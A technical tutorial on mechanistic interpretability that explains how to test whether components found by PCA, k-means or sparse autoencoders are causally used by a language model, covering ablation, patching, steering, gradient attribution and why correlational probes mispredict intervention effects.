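# Testing whether components found by PCA, clustering or sparse dictionaries are used by a language model: ablation, patching and steering

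## Components found without labels, and what it means for a model to use one

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. In much of this work on language models, researchers first break the numbers inside a model into simpler parts, often with unsupervised methods, which look for structure in unlabelled data. They then try to establish what each part does. A part can stand out clearly in the numbers and have an obvious description without affecting the model's output. To find out whether a part affects the output, researchers intervene by changing it while the model runs and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run.

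### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of dozens of similar layers. At each token position, the model holds a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

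Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. (The equations omit a normalisation step that rescales the vector.) The activation at layer ℓ is therefore the vector for the input token plus everything the earlier blocks have added. Later layers take this sum as input, so changing it can change their outputs.

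The sum doesn't show where one contribution ends and another begins, though. The individual coordinates don't help much either, because no operation in the residual stream singles them out, and a quantity the model uses may lie along any direction. Single coordinates inside the MLP blocks (neurons) do have a special role, but researchers found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they looked for other units.

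### What PCA, k-means and sparse autoencoders optimise

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as running the model on a large body of unlabelled text, collecting the activations at some layer, and giving them to an algorithm that looks for structure. Researchers hope that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the computation.

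Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which activations vary most. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the first principal direction is the unit vector u that solves

$$\max_{\|u\|=1} \; u^\top \Sigma\, u$$

and each further direction solves the same problem while staying at right angles to the ones before it. This is an old tool: Elman applied it in 1991 to the internal states of a small recurrent network, to follow how they moved as the network read a sentence word by word.

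The k-means algorithm sorts activations into K clusters. It chooses K centre points, or centroids, so that the squared distance from each activation to its nearest centroid is as small as possible in total:

$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K} \; \sum_i \min_k \|h_i - \mu_k\|^2$$

PCA cannot return more directions than the activation has coordinates, and many researchers suspect that models represent far more things than that, by letting directions overlap and having only a few of them present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network built for this case. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of scores z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions weighted by those scores. The standard training objective is

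$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|h - (W_{\text{out}}\, z + b_{\text{out}})\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 \right], \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, h + b_{\text{in}})$$

where σ is a nonlinear function that sets many scores to exactly zero. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the scores and so pushes most of them to zero. Counting the nonzero scores would express the aim more directly, but the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can do nothing with it. Most designs also hold each decoder direction at length one, since otherwise the SAE could shrink all its scores, stretch its directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. Some variants drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest scores. Each unit of the SAE, with its score and its direction, is a latent. Principal directions, clusters and latents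 are all components in what follows.

None of the three formulas contains the model's output. An activation at layer ℓ depends only on the layers up to ℓ, so if someone replaced the weights in every later layer with random numbers, PCA, k-means and the SAE would return exactly the same components, even though the new layers would make no sensible use of them. In a real model, training shaped the lower and upper layers together, which is a reason to expect some of the components to matter to later computation, but it doesn't help identify which ones.

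Several different sparse dictionaries can reach a similar value of the SAE training objective, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, which argues that interpretability should state its claims in the language of causal inference. A low training loss therefore does not identify one set of latents as the right one, and whether the model uses those latents is a separate question.

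### The reading side and the writing side

A component has a reading side, which determines how its score is computed from an activation, and a writing side, which is the direction it contributes to the activation. In PCA, both sides use the same vector, u. The score is the projection of the (centred) activation on u, and the contribution is that score times u. An SAE latent has two vectors. A row of the encoder matrix, a bias and a nonlinear cut-off determine its score, and a column of the decoder matrix gives the direction it contributes. For a cluster, reading means finding the centroid nearest to the activation, and that centroid is the closest equivalent to a writing side.

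An SAE needs separate vectors for reading and writing each direction because its directions can overlap. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is five times the second direction and contains none of the first. Its projection on (1, 0) is still 3, so a method that reads and writes with the same vector would wrongly detect the first direction. Reading with (1, −0.75) instead gives 0 for this activation and still gives 1 for (1, 0). With many more directions than coordinates, no set of linear readings can avoid all such interference, and the cut-off has to filter out what remains.

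When a researcher changes a latent's score from z to z′, the activation moves by (z′ − z) times the latent's decoder direction. The encoder has no further part in this, so the intervention tests the decoder direction, even though the latent's label usually comes from the texts that the encoder scores highly. The SAE is also separate from the model, whose later layers have their own weights and may or may not respond to the decoder direction.

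The SAE also fails to reconstruct part of the activation, called the SAE error term. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2024 result in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents raised the model's prediction loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. To keep this damage out of their measurements, researchers normally leave the error term in place during an intervention, so that only the chosen score changes.

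### Covarying with the output and changing it

Three claims about a component are easy to run together:

1. its score covaries with some property of the input;
2. its score covaries with the model's output;
3. changing its score would change the output.

Suppose a model answers letters to a company, in German if the letter is in German and in English otherwise. One of its components has a high score when the letter is in German. Another has a high score when the letter's opening quotation marks sit at the bottom of the line, as they do in German. If every German letter in the sample contains such marks and no English letter does, the quotation-mark component covaries perfectly with both a property of the input and the language of the reply. But suppose the later layers' computation of the reply's language depends only on the language component. Setting the quotation-mark score to zero for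 a German letter would then leave the reply German, even though that score perfectly predicts the reply's language in the sample.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Both scores are 1 for German letters and 0 for English ones, and the log-odds of a German reply are 6 times the language score, minus 3. A regression of the log-odds on the quotation-mark score gives a slope of 6, even though changing that score has no effect. More letters of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the two scores agree in all of them. The general proof that covariation does not determine an effect relies on the same gap in the data.

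Joshi and colleagues place such claims on Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder, with associations at the bottom, the effects of interventions in the middle, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular instance, at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In their running example, refusal of a harmful request is "decodable" at a layer if a simple classifier (a probe) can predict it from that layer's activations. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. The count depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, and researchers may use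 those verbs out of habit, so it is better evidence of how papers word their findings than of how many findings are wrong.

This failure does occur in trained networks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, where the right algorithm is known. Probes recover nesting depth, distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack, which has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance from the residual stream has almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking the attention link that fetches the top of the stack makes performance collapse. The two effects are not strictly comparable, because one intervention removes directions and the other blocks a link between positions, but the near-zero effect for depth and distance doesn't depend on that comparison.

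A model can also use activations from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, exchanging the activations at the positions that cover the objects flips the answer, although probes recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but exchanging the activations no longer affects the answer. A researcher who searched for decodable positions would therefore have chosen the final layer, where the exchange has no effect. The study tests whole activations in image models, so it bears on SAE latents in a language model only by analogy.

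*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares ranking SAE latents by correlational importance (association with inputs or outputs) with ranking them by causal importance (how much an intervention changes the output). In one example, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that uses only activations and outputs selected 39 latents for the task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changes the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raises it to 0.403, although the edit to the activation is only a quarter of the size. The 23rd latent had evidently been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues say they chose this example after seeing their aggregate results, so it illustrates what can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

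### A definition of "used"

Call a component *used* if changing its score changes the model's output, for a stated task, at a stated site, under a stated intervention. Barez and colleagues give the quantity to measure. For a behaviour B, represented by a set of prompts x, and a component S,

$$s(S, B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\left[ M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \text{ref}})) \right]$$

where f(x) is the ordinary run, the other run has the component's score replaced by some reference value, and M is a number that summarises the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

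Any claim about whether a model uses a component needs to specify the task, the site and the intervention. The invented model doesn't use the quotation-mark component to choose a language, but it may need it a few lines later to close a quotation. The site means the layer and token positions, and the counting models show how much the result can change between a middle layer and the last one. The choice of intervention can also change the result. If a component's score always stays close to 20, replacing the score with its average barely moves the activation, while replacing it with zero moves it a long way, so the two interventions could well give opposite answers.

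The average effect can also be near zero even when the model uses the component. If removing a component raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, s is zero. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting coverage, the fraction of prompts on which the effect exceeds some minimum size. The minimum is needed because almost any edit to an activation changes the output at least slightly.

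### Ablation, patching and steering

Most of the evidence on whether a model uses a component comes from three interventions. *Ablation* replaces the component's score with a reference value, such as zero or a mean, to test whether the model depends on the component for the task. *Patching* replaces the score with its value from a run on another prompt, to test whether the component carries what distinguishes the two prompts. *Steering* adds a multiple of the component's direction to the activation, to test whether this can change the output.

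The choice of prompts limits what patching can show. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher takes activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and puts them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched activations carry information about which country is in question. Patching between these prompts can't show which activations carry information common to both, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

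Researchers often report these results as necessity and sufficiency. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is ablated. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance with the component ablated to normal performance, so a fall in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.75. A component is *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs with that component alone. They give two tests for sufficiency. In one, the researcher replaces everything outside the component with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In the other, the researcher patches the component from a prompt that contains the relevant information into a run on a prompt that lacks it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. The patching test is easier to pass because the rest of the model is still working and can contribute to the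 behaviour.

Other papers use "sufficient" and "necessary" even more loosely. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a target language, and necessary if suppressing it worsens reasoning in a reference language. It also requires that intervening on matched random features not have the same effect, and it states that meeting these criteria does not establish logical sufficiency or necessity. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity. They treat it as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which requires specifying what is held fixed, and they do not accept that an average over prompts establishes it.

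Neither property implies the other. Suppose that either of two components is enough to produce an answer, and that both are active on a given prompt. Ablating one changes nothing because the other remains, but patching it into a prompt where both were inactive produces the answer. If the answer instead requires both components, ablating either one removes the answer, but patching in only one does not produce it. The same component can therefore count as used under one intervention and unused under the other, even when both experiments are done correctly.

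## Why covariation does not determine the effect of an intervention

In the German letters example, more data could not have revealed the mistake, because the two scores always varied together. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any kind of component and edit. They also work out where the error comes from when predicting an intervention's effect from a correlation, and measure it in four language models.

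### The effect of an edit and two ways to predict it

Let H be the vector formed by stacking the activations at every token position after the first, and let F(H) be the log-probability that the rest of the model then gives to the right answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to this vector, and the edit can differ from prompt to prompt because it is a function of H. Steering at the last position adds the same multiple of a latent's decoder direction d on every prompt. Setting a latent to zero instead subtracts its score times d at each position, so a prompt is not edited if the latent's score is zero at every position.

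Measuring the average effect, E[F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H)], requires a new run of the model on every prompt for every edit. For small edits there is a shortcut. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes per unit of change in each coordinate of H, so the dot product of the edit and the gradient approximates the change in the output. Its average over prompts is the attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

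One backward pass (the computation that training uses to find how each weight affects the loss) gives the whole gradient for a prompt. Researchers can then estimate the effects of any number of edits using only dot products. Interpretability researchers have used this method, called attribution patching, since 2023, mostly to save computing time. Guo and colleagues use the estimate as the quantity that correlational evidence should predict.

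The rival prediction needs no gradients. Record a latent's score S and the output Y on natural prompts, and fit a straight line, whose slope is β = cov(S, Y)/var(S). Then suppose that the output will move along this line when the edit changes the score. If the edit changes the score by δ on average, the *probe-implied change* is

$$\rho(\Delta) = \beta\,\delta$$

In most of the experiments, S is the projection of the last position's activation onto d, so steering by one unit gives δ = 1 and the probe-implied change is β.

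Researchers who look for latents seldom compute β. They rank latents by correlation, or by the difference in mean score between two classes of prompts. For a given score and output, rescaling the correlation gives β, as does rescaling the class-mean difference when the output has two values. Anyone who uses such a ranking to predict how much an edit will change the output ends up using β or something close to it.

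### Two functions that agree on every natural activation

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and the later layers compute F(x₁, x₂) = x₂. Across inputs, the output rises by exactly 1 for each unit of x₁, so a probe that reads the first coordinate predicts that adding 1 to x₁ will raise the output by 1. But this edit changes the activation to (X + 1, X), and the output is still X.

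Later layers that compute a different function could have produced the same records. If they computed x₁, every natural activation would give the same output as before, but the edit would have an effect of 1. The function x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂) also agrees with the records for any number t, and under it the edit has an effect of t. The records therefore don't determine the edit's effect, because the edit separates two coordinates that are always equal in natural activations.

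The general argument has the same form. Let V be the set of all directions that can be built by combining differences between natural activations; in the example, V contains only multiples of (1, 1). Choose a vector ζ at right angles to everything in V, and any one natural activation x₀, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0)$$

For a natural activation x, the difference x − x₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F and F_ζ give the same output. Their gradients still differ by ζ everywhere. If ū is the average edit, the attribution under F_ζ is α + ū·ζ, and the exact effect of the intervention also shifts by ū·ζ. Whenever ū has some part outside V, the effect can therefore take any real value, depending on ζ. Correlations, rank tests, class-mean differences and probe coefficients depend only on the recorded activations and outputs, so they are the same for F and F_ζ.

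Joshi and colleagues call the effect of the edit the *estimand*, meaning the quantity that would answer the question, and call the set of all functions that fit the records an *equivalence class*. If the estimand varies within the class, it is not identifiable from those records. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

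Guo and colleagues' proof assumes that the class of candidate functions for the later layers contains smooth functions and is closed under adding affine functions (a linear function plus a constant), so that F_ζ is a candidate whenever F is. No class of real language models strictly satisfies this assumption, because a log-probability can never exceed zero and F plus a linear function eventually does. For a one-token answer, this is easy to fix by adding the linear term to the log-odds of the answer instead. The result is a valid probability, and the candidates still agree on natural activations and can differ just as freely elsewhere. A more serious objection would be to show that trained transformers can't differ from one another in this way, in which case the conclusion would not apply to them. Assuming that F does not bend too sharply isn't enough, because adding a linear function doesn't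 change its curvature. Limiting how steep F can be would narrow the range of possible effects, but could easily leave their sign undetermined.

This result rules out learning the effect of an intervention from recorded activations and outputs alone. The researcher can still learn it by using the model's weights. One backward pass computes the model's actual gradient on the given prompts, which shows which of the candidate functions' gradients is correct there.

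How often an edit leaves V depends on the prompts. If every prompt begins "The capital of", the activations at those words are identical across prompts, so the data can't show what editing them would do, however many countries the researcher adds. At positions where activations vary, it is less clear how often edits leave V. Guo and colleagues compare only prompts with the same task, the same answer and the same length in tokens, so each group has at most eleven prompts and V has at most ten dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lies outside V. But nearly any direction in a space of several thousand dimensions would lie mostly outside a ten-dimensional subspace, so this figure reflects the size of the groups at least as much as it reflects the models. If activations in the wider population vary in every direction, V is the whole space and the data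 do in principle determine the effect of a small edit, although a straight line fitted to the data can still predict that effect wrongly.

### Three ways for the probe to be wrong

The error of the probe splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

Here s is the *Stein residual*, c is the *omitted-variable term*, and e is the *edit-gradient covariance*. Each term appears alone in some small example.

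The Stein residual arises because a regression slope compares outputs at different activations, while the gradient describes the function near each one. Suppose the activation is a single number, −1 or 1 with equal probability, and F(x) = x³. The line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the derivative 3x² equals 3 at both. For an edit that adds 1, the probe therefore predicts a change of 1 and the attribution is 3, which gives s = −2. The attribution is not exact either, since adding 1 changes the output by 1 on one prompt and by 7 on the other, an average of 4. The residual vanishes if F is a straight line or if the activations follow a normal distribution, however curved F is. For example, the regression slope of X³ on a standard normal X is 3, the same as the average derivative. The general result for normal distributions is Charles Stein's identity from 1981, which gives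 the term its name. It does not cover sparse scores, which are zero on most inputs and large on a few, and so are far from normal.

The case H = (X, X) shows the omitted-variable term, with c = 1. Econometricians have long known the equivalent error in regression, where the effect of a variable left out of the equation is attributed to a variable left in. This error arises with SAE latents in two situations. First, a dictionary can spread one concept over several latents whose scores rise and fall together, so editing one leaves the others in place. Second, the edit may act at token positions that the probe does not read. For example, if a latent fires on the name of a country in the middle of a prompt and never on the last word, a probe that reads only the last word predicts that removing the latent will do nothing, regardless of the actual effect.

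To illustrate the edit-gradient covariance, suppose the activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, F(x) = x²/4, and the edit sets the activation to zero. When the activation is 0, the edit and the gradient x/2 are both 0. When it is 2, the edit is −2 and the gradient is 1, so the edit is large exactly where the output is sensitive to it. Averaging the product of edit and gradient over prompts gives an attribution of −1. The average edit, −1, times the average gradient, ½, is only −½, which is also what the probe predicts, since its slope is ½. The remaining −½ is the covariance. Steering has no covariance term because it makes the same edit on every prompt. Ablation does, and the term can be large for a latent that fires rarely. In the four models that Guo and colleagues tested, the covariance from setting a latent to zero was larger than the product of the averages for between 17% and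 52% of latents, and including it reversed the predicted sign for between 4% and 26%.

In the last toy case, setting the activation to zero changes the output by 0 on half the prompts and by −1 on the others, an average of −½. The probe gives the correct average, while the attribution is too large by a factor of two. The probe can be right here because the edit turns one natural activation into another, and the data already contain the output at both. The three terms measure the difference between the probe and the attribution, and the attribution can itself be inaccurate when the edit is large.

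### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the omitted-variable problem earlier, in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses classifiers that use signals from many sensors to predict, for example, which hand a person is imagining moving. Researchers commonly took a large weight on a sensor as a sign that the brain area beneath it was involved.

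They give a case with two sensors. One records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the other records only the distractor, x₂ = d. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equally strong, although x₂ contains none of the signal. In another of their examples, the average of x₂ is the same in both conditions, yet the best classifier gives it twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination. The noise in the two sensors is correlated, and the weight on x₂ cancels it.

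They therefore distinguish the *filter*, the weights that extract a quantity from the data, from the *pattern*, which describes how that quantity shows up in the data. It is the same division as between an SAE latent's reading side and its writing side. For a single filter w, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{var}(w^\top x)}$$

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data. Each entry of a is the slope from regressing one sensor on the filter's output. With x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and s and d uncorrelated, the filter (1, −1) has the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal at the first sensor. Brain researchers still make this conversion; *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings for the same reason. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) carried the argument over to deep networks, noting that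 in a linear model the distractor largely determines which way the weight vector points.

The weights and patterns of language-model probes also point in different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 linear probes, trained on 25 tasks at three layers of two models, that separate "recovering" from "failed" internal states. It compares directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference between the two class means is 0.99. Between a probe's weights and its pattern, it is only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also vary more with the training data. Among five versions of each probe, trained on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar have a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the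 weights and 0.99 for the patterns. A researcher who edits activations along a probe's weights is therefore moving them mostly in a direction in which the two class means don't differ.

A probe's slope predicts the effect of moving the activation along the probe's *pattern*, which changes every coordinate that normally varies with the score. The intervention moves the activation only along d. The omitted-variable term c is the difference between these two moves, multiplied by the average gradient. When H = (X, X), the pattern is (1, 1), and adding (1, 1) to the activation would raise the output by 1, as the probe predicts.

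Like the filter, the pattern does not establish causal effects. In the same case, it gives both coordinates an equal share, although the later layers ignore one of them. Haufe and colleagues motivate their distinction with a surgeon who must decide where to cut without damaging a brain function. The surgeon can use the pattern to avoid cutting at a sensor where the signal is absent, but not to establish that the rest of the brain depends on the signal where it is present.

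### The size of the gap in four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE on the residual stream at one layer. These models are small by current standards, and the newest is from 2024. The eleven tasks include recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, completing patterns set by examples in the prompt, and two-digit arithmetic. They used about four fifths of the 8,828 prompts to select latents and nearly all the rest to test them.

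They selected latents with FDFI, the statistical method from the "Turkish" example, which scores how much each latent contributes to predicting the output and allows for correlations among latents. For each selected latent, they computed β and the attribution of a one-unit steering edit. In separate runs, they set the latent to zero and recorded the change in the answer's log-probability. They had fixed the design of these comparisons before computing the outcomes.

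| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent–task pairs compared under steering | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| The same share if sampling noise were the only difference | 22.6% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 17.0% |
| Ablations whose sign the gradient predicts | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations whose sign the probe predicts | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
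| Correlation of the gradient's prediction with the ablation effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

For the median latent, the probe coefficient is about 20 to 35 times as large as the attribution. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term are each at least roughly half as large as the coefficient, so neither alone explains the difference.

Part of this gap is noise, because a slope fitted within groups of a few prompts is a rough estimate, and a rough estimate of a small number is often large. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the coefficient equals the attribution apart from sampling error, and the attribution still appeared to be only 7% to 23% of the coefficient. The observed shares are lower than all 20,000 simulated medians in each model, so noise does not explain the whole gap. But the headline figure of 2.8% to 4.6% overstates how far apart the two quantities would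 be with unlimited data. When each pair was tested separately, 227 of the 756 had a gap distinguishable from zero. Across all pairs, the coefficient and the attribution disagree in sign no more often than noise would produce, but they disagree in 27 of the 141 pairs where both are clearly nonzero.

In a more direct check that didn't rely on attribution, the researchers took the ten latents with the largest coefficients for each task and steered with them on fresh prompts, by a quarter of the standard deviation of each latent's score. In the median, the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the measured effects. The attribution matched the measured effects almost perfectly. This is some evidence that the attribution was calculated correctly, but it is a weak test, because steps this small changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent, and any correct derivative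 should predict such small changes.

The single-latent ablations are a harder test because the size of each edit depends on the latent's score. The gradient predicts the sign correctly more than 90% of the time. It predicts size less well in the two Gemma models, where its predictions correlate with the measured effects at about 0.6. The probe scores only 17% to 35%, below the rate expected from guessing, because a prediction of exactly zero counts as a disagreement and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last position. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the pairs had a non-negligible attribution but a probe-implied change near zero, almost always because the latent was inactive there. The signs were actually opposite in 11% to 24% of pairs.

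A probe limited to the last token may be an unfairly weak comparison. Guo and colleagues later fitted probes to scores averaged over all positions, and the blind spot nearly disappeared. However, the attribution was still only 6% to 30% of what these probes implied, and the signs disagreed in 16% to 54% of cases. The discrepancy also remained with a different dictionary. On the three models with a second SAE of acceptable quality, the latents with the largest coefficients again had attributions below 1% of those coefficients.

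### Choosing latents, and edits too large for a gradient

A badly scaled forecast might still rank latents in the right order, which is enough for choosing one to edit. With steering steps of one standard deviation, the latent with the largest attribution also had the largest measured response in all 28 combinations of model and task that had at least two selected latents. Choosing by FDFI score found the latent with the largest response in 4 combinations and choosing by probe coefficient found it in 2, compared with about 3 expected from random choice.

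In a comparison closer to practice, the researchers used several rules to choose sets of up to ten latents, then set each whole set to zero on prompts that had not been used to choose it (except that FDFI kept its original selection). In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by class-mean differences in 24 combinations, and than sets chosen by FDFI in 23. Attribution's average effect was larger than FDFI's in three of the four models but smaller in Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference includes zero once it allows for the choice of tasks. So at least one rule that uses only activations and outputs does not clearly do worse than attribution. The comparison also somewhat favours attribution, because that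 rule chooses the set with the largest predicted effect and the researchers then score each set by the size of its effect. They designed this comparison after seeing their aggregate results.

The "Turkish" example was also selected, under a rule that admitted only factual tasks in which the attribution set had beaten the FDFI set. Only one combination of model and task qualified. In this example, the gradient-based predictions for individual latents were close to the measured effects. In standardised units, the predicted change for the 23rd-ranked latent was 0.224 and the measured change was 0.201; for the top-ranked latent they were 0.012 and 0.015. The predictions were worse for another prompt from the same task, about the most widely spoken language in Italy. Setting ten latents to zero together lowered the probability of "Italian" for both the attribution set and the FDFI set, although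 the summed predictions for each set were positive.

Gradient attribution is also less accurate for larger edits. Guo and colleagues steered by multiples of the highest score each latent reached on the test prompts. At that maximum, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%, and ranking by attribution identified the most responsive latent in only 5 of the 28 combinations, little better than chance. The model's top choice for the first word of the answer changed in 5% to 22% of runs at the smaller strength and in 30% to 68% at the larger one. The gradient is therefore less reliable for the edits that more often change the model's output, and a researcher who plans to use an edit of that size has to run the model with the edit in place.

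## Ablation: removing a component

Ablation replaces a component's score with another number, which the later layers still receive, although researchers often describe this as deleting the component. The result depends on which number the researcher chooses, where in the model the edit happens, and whether other parts of the model can do the same job.

### The formula and its reference values

Let u be a unit direction, s = uᵀh the score of the activation h on that direction, and r the reference value. Ablation replaces h with

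$$h' = h - (s - r)\,u$$

The new activation has a score of r, and everything at right angles to u stays as it was. The usual methods differ only in their choice of r:

| Method | Reference value r |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average score over a set of prompts |
| Position-mean ablation | the average score at the same token position |
| Resample ablation | the score from another prompt, drawn at random |

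Setting a principal component to zero can mean zeroing either its score or the raw projection uᵀh. PCA usually computes scores from centred activations, so they average zero over the data and zeroing one is mean ablation. Zeroing the raw projection is often a much larger edit, and for the first principal component the two edits can lead to opposite conclusions.

To remove several principal directions at once, put them in the columns of a matrix U and their reference values in a vector r:

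$$h' = h - U\,(U^\top h - r)$$

With r = 0 this is (I − UUᵀ)h. With mean ablation it is μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ), where μ is the mean activation. The directions must have length one and be at right angles to each other, as principal directions are. If they overlap, the researcher first has to find an orthonormal basis for the space they span, because otherwise the edit subtracts the overlap more than once. With two identical directions, for example, subtracting both projections would turn a score of s into −s.

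For an SAE latent, write the activation as everything the decoder adds up plus the SAE error term ε:

$$h = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + \varepsilon, \qquad h' = h - (z_j - r)\,d_j$$

The edit leaves ε and all the other latents' contributions in place. Projecting out the latent's decoder direction can remove part of those contributions, because the other latents' directions may not be orthogonal to it. In the earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the activation (3, 4) contains only the second latent. Setting the first latent's score to zero changes nothing, but projecting out (1, 0) reduces the second latent's contribution to (0, 4).

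The effect of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean, especially for sparse latents. If a latent fires on 1% of ordinary text with a score of 10, its mean there is 0.1, and mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. If the mean is instead taken over task prompts where the latent always fires at about 10, mean ablation on those prompts changes almost nothing, while zero ablation removes the latent's whole contribution.

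### Presence and variation

Suppose h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), so the score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Suppose also that the mean score is 2 and that the later layers add the first coordinate of h to half the second. The normal output is then 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5.

Zero ablation subtracts 2.6u, which gives (1.44, −1.08) and an output of 0.9. The output falls by 2.6, which is how much the component adds to it. Mean ablation subtracts only 0.6u, which gives (2.64, 0.52) and an output of 2.9. The output falls by 0.6, which is the part of the component's effect that comes from this input's score being above the mean.

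Averaged over many inputs, zero ablation lowers the output of this linear readout by 2, while mean ablation changes it by exactly zero because the effects on inputs with above-average and below-average scores cancel. A researcher who uses mean ablation should therefore measure the size of the change on each input, or a loss, rather than the signed average. The mean squared change under mean ablation is the variance of the score. Under resample ablation it is twice the variance, because the replacement varies too.

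*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the choice of reference value can decide whether a part of a model counts as relevant. Its example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the connection looks irrelevant, while zero ablation destroys it, so the connection looks essential. A mean pooled over all positions would destroy it too, which is a reason to use a separate mean for each position. An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods used resample ablation but scored the results against an answer key that assumed zero ablation, and the methods seemed to fail. When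 Miller and colleagues used the matching key and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the key perfectly.

They make the same point about a well-studied task in GPT-2, where the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Zero ablation tests both the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next and the parts that determine which name. Mean ablation over similar sentences tests only the second, because it preserves the information that a name should come next.

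A reference value can also do more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put reference values on a common scale. Take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false variant of it. If the component's scores on them have midpoint m, then replacing the score s with r is a *dose* of

$$\lambda = \frac{r - m}{s - m}$$

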